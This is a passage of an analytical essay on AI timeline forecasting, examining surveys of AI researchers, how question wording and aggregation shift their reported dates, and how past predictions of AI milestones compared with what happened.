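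The o3 model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 scored 53% at its medium setting, so the December figures were partly due to a special version of the model and heavy spending. Someone who followed only chatbots' direct answers had about three months' warning, from o1-preview. Following how scores rose with computing per puzzle could have given six months' warning, but knowing to watch that curve in June 2024 would have taken unusual judgement or luck.

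## Surveys of AI researchers: the dates they give and why the dates vary

AI researchers are better placed than almost anyone to notice such signs, and pollsters have asked them for dates for about twenty years. Their latest answers differ by decades. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, according to Playtech, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median respondent therefore expected it by about 2031. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, who answered in April and May, gave a median date of 2050. In the latest round of the survey that Katja Grace leads for AI Impacts, researchers put the 50% date at 2042 when asked about tasks and 2098 when asked about occupations.

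Differences in definition explain some of the variation in dates. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training. A system could meet that description even if it did no physical work, whatever it cost. But definitions don't fully explain the gap between 2042 and 2098, because Grace's team picked the people who gave those dates in the same way and questioned them in the same month, about milestones that should arrive almost together.

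### Four rounds of one survey

Grace's team surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the first two surveys, it wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at either of two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. From 2023 it also included researchers who had published at three other leading conferences or in a journal.

| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
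|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three rounds are from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last are from Portfolio. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the 2024 answers, releasing them in September 2026. That April, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the most recent figure. Anyone who quoted the survey that summer was using opinions that researchers had formed before the first models trained to reason at length appeared.

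### How far individuals disagree

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a poll that the two philosophers ran in 2012 and 2013 and first published in 2016. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was less demanding than the later one, requiring only that a machine carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The full results are on the website of PT-AI, a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised.

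| Group | Replies | Median year for even odds | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2092 | 166 years |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2073 | 144 years |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 2097 | 200 years |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 2081 | 153 years |

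The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical answer lies from the mean, is 153 years because a few people named dates centuries away. If the answers had spread evenly on both sides of the mean, 2081, many would have fallen before 1930, but nobody names a past year for a future event. The distant dates also pulled the mean 41 years beyond the median.

Another seven respondents said the chance would never reach 50%, and 28, or about one in six, said it would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages. If they had counted "never" as later than any date, the median date for a 90% chance would have been later than the 2075 they reported.

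The medians of the four groups were within ten years of one another, so a person's group was a weak predictor of the date they gave. But the composition of the sample still mattered. People who had attended conferences on AGI, and had presumably already decided that it was feasible, were much more likely to reply than the most-cited authors. They made up 42% of the sample, and their median, 2040, was also the overall median.

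The respondents also had a poor idea of how machines would reach general intelligence. Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most, allowing several answers. Cognitive science came first, with 47.9%. Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience, which is more or less Hawkins's programme, got 42%. Artificial neural networks came fourth and large datasets sixth, although today's systems combine the two. Almost a third chose methods not yet known. A forecaster who is wrong about the route can still be right about the date, but only by luck or because several routes would take about as long.

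### Whether experts differ from everyone else

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) analyzed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Hawkins's "under 20 years" falls in the same range, which is near enough to be exciting but too far away for the prediction to be tested soon.

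Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. People who distrust expert timelines have often cited this finding, which would imply that knowing about AI adds nothing to a forecast. Grace pointed out in 2016 that the public dataset did not sort the predictors into experts and non-experts, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a spreadsheet. When AI Impacts did sort the predictors, it found that AGI researchers expected human-level AI well before other AI researchers did. That doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

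Smaller polls give an even wider range. At AI@50, a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of respondents said computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would never happen. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* notes that nobody knows how many people answered. Many were probably students, and some may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness.

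For a 2018 book, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 of the most prominent people in AI and asked each for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance that AGI had been built. According to The Verge (2018), 18 answered, with an average of 2099, but only two let Ford print their names with their answers. Ray Kurzweil said 2029 and Rodney Brooks said 2200, the earliest and latest dates in the book. Ford suspected that the others who gave early dates did not want to be held to them.

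One of Ford's interviewees, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, made much the same argument as Hawkins. He said the breakthroughs needed for AGI had "nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines", so nobody could map them out. He cited Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy, which he said Szilard proved wrong about 16 hours later. But Szilard had only thought of the chain reaction by then, and the first working one took another nine years. Russell's remark about datasets also looks less plausible now, because much of the progress since 2018 has come from training larger networks on more data with faster machines.

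### Asking for a year or for a probability

In every round, Grace's team has randomly split the respondents into two halves. It asks one half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A respondent with consistent beliefs would give the same forecast either way. Because the split is random, the two halves should hold the same opinions on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording.

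The difference is very large. Adamczewski gives the raw medians for 2023:

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| How many years until a 10% chance of HLMI? | 5 years |
| Until a 50% chance? | 20 years |
| Until a 90% chance? | 50 years |
| How likely is HLMI within 10 years? | 10% |
| Within 20 years? | 30% |
| Within 40 years? | 50% |

Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability gave high-level machine intelligence even odds in 20 years. Those asked to name a probability for a given year gave it a 30% chance in that time and even odds only after 40 years. Grace and colleagues get a similar ratio from the averaged curves, with even odds after 17 years in one group and 34 in the other. They found the same bias in 2016 and 2022. It also affects forecasts about ordinary jobs. When asked about automating the work of a shop assistant, the group that supplied probabilities gave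 a median of 50% by 2043, while about 85% of the group that supplied years named 2043 or earlier for even odds.

Respondents probably take the numbers in a question as hints. Someone who reads "within 40 years" may think of 40 years as a normal wait, while someone asked to name a year gets no such hint. Neither group's answers are obviously closer to the truth. The published date of 2047 combines both, so it depends on the team's decision to make the groups the same size.

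Small probabilities are even more sensitive to wording. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "one in X", the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

### Every task and every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, including the task of combining the others skilfully, so machines could do that job too. HLMI therefore implies full automation of labour, and the chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of HLMI.

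Surveyed researchers expected full automation of labor decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual respondent contradicted themselves. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation. But the questions were assigned at random, so the researchers as a group did hold contradictory views.

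Grace and colleagues say they don't know why respondents gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, but they point out that the questions differed. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", such as a war that wrecked the world's laboratories. Respondents who feared such a disruption might have given later dates for full automation, but this can't plausibly explain the whole gap. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 results, the HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, the same year that the full automation curve reaches 50%. For disruption alone to turn 80% into 50%, respondents would have had to see a 37.5% chance of a disruption that permanently prevents automation.

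The order of the questions seems a more likely cause. People asked about full automation had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated. So they had just been imagining one of the hardest jobs to automate when they gave a date for all jobs. The HLMI group did not answer these questions first and could think about tasks in general.

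Some respondents may also have confused feasibility with adoption, as the 2026 review of AGI forecasting did. Specialists made that mistake while writing a review, so people spending fifteen minutes on a questionnaire could make it too. The word "occupation" also brings to mind employers, unions and licences in a way that "task" doesn't.

The survey contains a third estimate, closer to the HLMI date. Grace's team asked researchers how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own area had happened since they began working in it. If there had been no progress before they started, someone who had seen a quarter of it in five years would expect the rest to take another 15 at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, against 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said their area had moved faster in the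 second half of their time in it. But reaching human level in one area is much easier than reaching it in all of them.

### Different headlines from the same answers

The date a survey reports also depends on how thousands of answers are combined. Averaging the years lets a few enormous answers distort the result. In 2023, the median answer for when full automation would reach a 50% chance was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. Grace's team instead averages the probabilities for each year, which prevents one person's huge number from dominating. But respondents who think full automation is almost impossible still hold the average down for centuries, and the curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

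Adamczewski takes the median of the probabilities for each year and combines the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2023 survey can therefore give a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on the question and the method. Adamczewski found that journalists and other writers had reported 2047 far more often than 2116, the date for occupations. He has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, but he is much surer that a summary should show how much respondents disagree. The middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

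Adamczewski found that opinion on full automation was polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near one, so the average reflects hardly anyone's view.

### How the dates moved

Between 2016 and the summer of 2022, the forecast date for HLMI moved by one year. Over the next 14 months or so, to October 2023, it came forward by 13 years, and the date for full automation came forward by 48. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during those months. Expert opinion therefore went through something like one of Hawkins's steps.

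A statistical test on the half of respondents who supplied years found a probability of about one in 10,000 that so large a change in the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arise by chance. The 2023 round included authors from new conferences, but their opinions were similar to those of authors from the original two, so the wider sample is unlikely to explain the change. Dates for individual tasks moved by only one year on average, which makes sense because most of those tasks were already expected soon.

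In the 2024 survey, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved another five years earlier, and the date for full automation another 18. Portfolio notes that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 in the eight years after the first survey. Since 2022 the dates have moved only earlier, which is consistent with researchers reacting too slowly to advances, but two changes are little evidence of that. Before 2022, the date for full automation had moved 28 years later.

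ChatGPT led researchers to expect HLMI sooner, but their expectations of what would follow it barely changed. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, surveys by Grace's team presented the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. Each time, the median respondent rated the argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

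### Who answers

In 2023 about 15% of the people Grace's team contacted took part. In 2024 the team sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies (10%), then removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The survey alone can't show whether the nine in ten who did not reply hold quite different views.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote, defends the method. Response rates of about 10% are normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people, and a larger recent survey of AI researchers had a rate of only 4%. The team offered payment and sent reminders, and its 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". Of the people who began the survey, 95% reached the last page. Grace also found that respondents who had hardly thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction as everybody else. This is good evidence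 that worried people did not produce the survey's figures on risk, but weaker evidence about dates, which enthusiasts could bias without being worried.

The survey's known biases mostly make AGI look further away. In each of the first three rounds, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. In 2016 the Asian group expected it in 30 years and the North American group in 74. In 2023 the Asian group was only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher contacted. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences from which the team draws its sample. These employees see unreleased systems and might name earlier dates, although they also have reasons to believe their employers' publicity.

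Each of these effects is probably smaller than the differences caused by wording, and they matter less when comparing rounds. If the same sort of people fail to reply every time, the date in any one round may be wrong by an unknown number of years, but the change between rounds will be about right. The survey is therefore better evidence that researchers' opinions moved sharply after 2022 than it is for any particular forecast date.

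### What the median of a crowd is worth

Grace argues that governments have to act on guesses about the future, and that the pooled guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She does not claim that the dates researchers give are highly reliable. Her argument seems right, but pooling helps less if the researchers all make the same mistake.

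Suppose each person's error has a standard deviation of *s* years, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. The error of the average of *n* people's forecasts then has a variance of *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). If *s* is 30 years and the errors are independent (*r* = 0), averaging 1,000 forecasts cuts the typical error to about one year. If *r* is 0.25, the typical error is still about 15 years, and averaging 10,000 forecasts hardly reduces it.

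The jump after 2022 suggests that respondents' errors were closely related. None of the 738 people who answered that summer had seen ChatGPT or what followed it, and a larger sample would have lacked the same evidence. Grace and colleagues note that the uncertainty band around the average forecast in their graphs was narrower in 2023 because more people had replied, not because their forecasts had converged.

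Surveys are still useful for ruling out extreme views. A politician in 2016 could have learned from the survey that some serious researchers expected human-level machines within a lifetime, but not whether to prepare for 2040 or 2060.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which began in June 2025, tries to fix several of these problems. It surveys the same people each time instead of drawing a new sample. The Institute invited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from the AI industry whom decision-makers would be likely to consult. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), panelists in the first three waves spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. Most of the superforecasters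 earned the title in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, where they stayed accurate over several years, but those tournaments did not test forecasts that ran for decades.

The panel's best-known question describes three ways AI might develop by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a useful assistant. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes the rapid scenario, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The moderate scenario lies between them. One sceptical panelist wrote that major systems take longer than four or five years to change, and another expected thousands of bottlenecks that would become visible only once everything around them had sped up.

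Gizmodo reported that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, as the Institute itself had. But the Institute had asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled each scenario. An expert who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 23%, and so would one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid". The first expert, however, thinks the rapid scenario has no chance of being the panel's top choice. The Institute corrected the wording of its report after a critic raised this in the comments on its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

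In a separate study by some of the same researchers, 69 economists did give ordinary probabilities. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, they gave a 14% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 47% chance of moderate progress. The moderate scenario included semi-autonomous research laboratories and high-quality novels, so even the moderate forecast would have looked reckless ten years earlier.

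The panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so its results can distinguish changes of mind from changes in the sample. In the spring of 2026, nine months after the first wave, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individuals changed their answers much more than these averages did. Most stayed within a point of their old answer, but 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point.

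The superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts, with a median of 2047 against 2050. They expected AI to manage software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. Two later waves covered AI's dangers and then its possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute reported them in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

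Events have already settled a few of the Institute's questions. In an earlier project in 2022, its experts expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and its superforecasters expected this in 2035. AI won one in July 2025. Levent Alpöge and Claude settled the panel's question about AI and the Millennium Prize problems 14 years before its 2040 deadline by proving the Riemann hypothesis. The organisations behind the Lean proof checker certified the proof in November 2026. A tenth of the experts had given the event in the question a chance of 10% or less. Those who gave high probabilities often cited the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities had presumably heard many such statements from AI companies and discounted this one.

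Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that AI experts underestimated progress over the past 18 months, though by less than superforecasters did. But the people who expect AGI soonest aren't necessarily the most reliable forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later, and found that both groups predicted the year's results about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of their disagreement was about what rapid progress on benchmarks would lead to, which a year of benchmark scores can't settle.

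## Forecasts of AI progress checked against what happened

Nobody can check the surveys' HLMI dates yet, but people have been forecasting AI since the 1950s, and many of their deadlines have passed.

### Simon, Minsky and Hinton

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would discover and prove an important new theorem. He published the speech with his colleague Allen Newell early in 1958. They had some grounds for confidence, because their program, the Logic Theorist, had recently proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. Ten years after the speech, the best chess program played like a mediocre club player. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about forty years after the forecast.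 In 1996 a program proved a new theorem that settled the Robbins problem in algebra, which had been open for some sixty years, though few mathematicians would have called it important.

In a 1990 book, Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the improvement of chess programs and concluded that one would beat the best human players by 2000, which was nearly right.

Simon forecast that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and they could not. In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who helped found the AI laboratory at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him. But he had written in a 1967 book that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which was also wrong. Neither man had a trend to extrapolate,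 because nobody had a scale that could measure both the programs of the day and a human mind.

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than they did within five years. He allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record of about 1,200 radiology places. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

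His forecast was more accurate about reading images than about radiologists' jobs. In a Swedish trial of 80,000 women, published in 2023, radiologists using AI found at least as many breast cancers as those working without it and had 44% less reading to do. But they still did the rest of the reading, and a hospital needs someone to carry out biopsies and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

### Mathematics tests and the olympiad

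In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company whose forecasters compete for prizes. He asked how well AI would do on four tests in each of the next four years. One test was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and about 50% by the middle of 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than they expected.

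The forecasts for the other three questions were more accurate. The forecasters underestimated language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, predicting 57% when the result was 67.5%. For recognising actions in video, they predicted 73% and the result was 75%. They slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would withstand deliberate tampering, predicting about 70% when the best system managed about 67%. Steinhardt said the forecasters had nevertheless expected faster progress than he had.

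The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament began in the summer of 2022, and nearly all of it took place after Minerva's result was public. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and they answered 172 questions. By 2025 it could score 38 of them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

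| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise can't refute a forecast of 2.3%, because events with that probability happen about once in 43 tries. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the questions were independent, and each column were one person's forecasts, the specialists would have given the whole set of outcomes a probability of about 0.2% and the superforecasters about 0.003%. The results would then favour the specialists by a factor of about 65. The questions were not independent, since better language models raised the scores on all of them, so the four results are closer to one big surprise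 than to four separate ones, and the true factor is much smaller.

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets the world's best school mathematicians six problems, worth seven points each, over two days. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six within the contestants' time limit and scored 35, the minimum for gold. This would have been easy to forecast a year earlier, because DeepMind's systems had scored 28 in July 2024, one point short of gold, but forecasters in 2022 had no comparable result to go on.

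Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years about how AI would develop. Christiano expects AI to improve quickly but fairly continuously, while Yudkowsky expects larger jumps. Late in 2021 they looked for a question on which they disagreed and settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

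Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought it unlikely that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability, so a reader who had thought their views of AI equally likely should now favor Yudkowsky's by about two to one. This small shift is justified only if each figure came from the forecaster's view of AI rather than from a quick guess about school mathematics. Christiano had revised his figure after looking up old problems and medal thresholds, while Yudkowsky said he would need to look into it more. Christiano also gave 4% to an AI solving the single hardest problem at any olympiad up to 2025. DeepMind's system solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five contestants managed, but it took days on some problems.

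### Single tasks in the surveys of AI researchers

Besides HLMI, Grace's team has asked AI researchers about dozens of particular tasks. Several of the dates from the first round, in 2016, have come due or the task has been overtaken:

| Task | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | about 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
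| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | about 2022 | No robot managed it by then |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python from examples | about 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this kind of task in 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top mark in the US advanced-placement history exam in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | about 2050 | DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper in 2025; the best human scored 90 |

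The researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast poker accurately, were within a few years on the two writing tasks, and were off by about 25 years on the Putnam mathematics competition. They were too optimistic about laundry. Over the next seven years, researchers moved most of these dates in the wrong direction. Grace and colleagues found that later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they could compare with 2016.

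Part of the problem is that, for each task, the team fits a curve that starts at the date of the survey. The date when the curve reaches a 50% chance therefore always falls after the survey, even if a machine has already done the task. The team kept every old task in the questionnaire, whether or not it thought AI had achieved it.

The 2023 survey added new tasks, including solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, "without more input from humans". About 250 researchers answered. They expected AI to manage 33 of the 39 tasks within ten years, but not this one. Their date for even odds of AI solving such a problem was later than 2047, their date for HLMI. HLMI covers every task, but it could still come first, because it requires only that machines do better than human workers, who had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems since the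 Clay Institute listed them.

AI met the survey's description in 2026, at least 21 years before that date, though one could argue about which event settled it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution, announced on 8 September, took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, according to *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a commentary from Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR. Mathematicians coordinated the run but did not contribute mathematical expertise. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is more famous but does not fit the survey's wording, because Alpöge chose the approach and worked with Claude for about six weeks.

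Even in the Navier–Stokes case, the agents may have had human input of a kind, through the work of Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster. The two had worked on the problem for about a year, and they allege that OpenAI learned of their work and raced to finish first, according to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*. The wording makes little difference to the score, however. The survey counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could implement it within a year if it chose to, so a task can become feasible up to a year before anybody does it. Even a much stricter reader would have to discount two solutions within eleven weeks to defend a forecast of the late 2040s.

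The researchers also wrongly expected machines to wire a new house well before solving a famous open problem. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers do things adults consider difficult, such as playing draughts, than things a one-year-old does without thinking. Specialists in mathematics did better at ranking the problems within their own field. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that everyone had agreed Navier–Stokes would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge were already getting close to solving it.

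### Other forecasts about the Millennium problems

Forecasters outside the surveys also gave low odds, though less extreme ones. When the Forecasting Research Institute put the question to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In hindsight, the 2040 forecast looks quite good but the 2027 forecast looks poor.

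Metaculus is a website that combines probabilities entered by volunteers. *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI* (isinlor, 2020) asks whether AI will be responsible for the next solution to one of these problems, and the combined forecast in November 2025 was 38%. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median date of December 2035, with a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. That question requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so it may stay open for some time after mathematicians accept the proof.

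The final forecast on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (2023) gave a 0.1% chance of a solution before July 2025. The deadline passed without one, but OpenAI had a solution fourteen months later. A forecaster who predicts each year that a famous problem will stay unsolved will build up an excellent record, but that record doesn't show when the problem will be solved.

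Forecasts changed little even after strong evidence. OpenAI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026, but forecasters still expected a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in 2035 a week before one appeared, according to a post by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes.

### Forecasts for 2025

The best-documented recent test is a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends to the public. At the end of 2024, it asked people where AI would stand a year later, and 421 replied. Epoch AI describes most of them as junior people in or near AI who heard of the survey through a newsletter or social media. Half expected HLMI by 2030, so as a group they expected it much sooner than the conference authors whom Grace's team surveys.

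Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results. The last column shows the actual gain as a percentage of the gain the median respondent expected, so 100% is a perfect forecast and anything lower means the forecast was too high.

| Question | At the start | Forecast | Result | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
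| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

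The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very accurate, but some respondents made theirs after OpenAI announced o3. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The o3 announcement came during that period and raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench record from 55% to nearly 72%, so people who replied in January had a much smaller increase left to forecast. The RE-Bench result is also weak evidence, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro set the score on five of its seven tasks and some stronger models had not been tested.

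Many respondents reasoned that companies would be reluctant to publish high Cybench scores, because those would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. For SWE-bench, they reasoned that companies train their models hard for the test and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI's writer thought the SWE-bench arguments were all sound and was puzzled that the forecast, made only a year ahead, was still seven points too high.

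Respondents made their largest error on revenue. The question gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With the right starting point, about $6.4 billion, a respondent who assumed that revenue would triple would have forecast $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8 times. One participant, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also reported forecasts that were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. This participant had expected AI enthusiasts to make the opposite error, overrating AI's usefulness and underrating its test scores.

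Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help a beginner, while concentrating on whether it could invent something new.

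### AI 2027 and other forecasts that their authors graded

Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people within months. They included many checkable figures. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) concluded that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the story.

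AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench, where it forecast a score of 85% by mid-2025 and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than forecast. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the result depends on the comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasting model behind AI 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as its published curve, which contained an error.

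These authors were mostly not lenient in grading their own forecasts. The median across their individual predictions was 84% of the story's pace, but they preferred a lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they thought should count for less. The annual State of AI Report (2026) is a little more generous. It had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard, and it counted this as correct because the model Kimi K3 came first on a ranking for web development, though it noted that this was not overall supremacy.

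The 65% grade soon began to look out of date. The scenario has AI making AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and early that year its authors judged reality to be well behind that pace. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was about twice the historical rate. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they are close enough that a forecast which looked too bullish in February may turn out to be about right by December.

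A second AI Digest survey covers 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes questions on benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI researchers' work. The questions run to the end of the year, so the organisers cannot score them before January 2027.

### Whether the errors point the same way

Simon, Minsky and Hinton forecast dates that were too early, and most forecasts of test scores since 2021 have been too late. The record doesn't support a simple rule that forecasters have swung from optimism to pessimism and that anybody reading a forecast date in 2026 should move it earlier.

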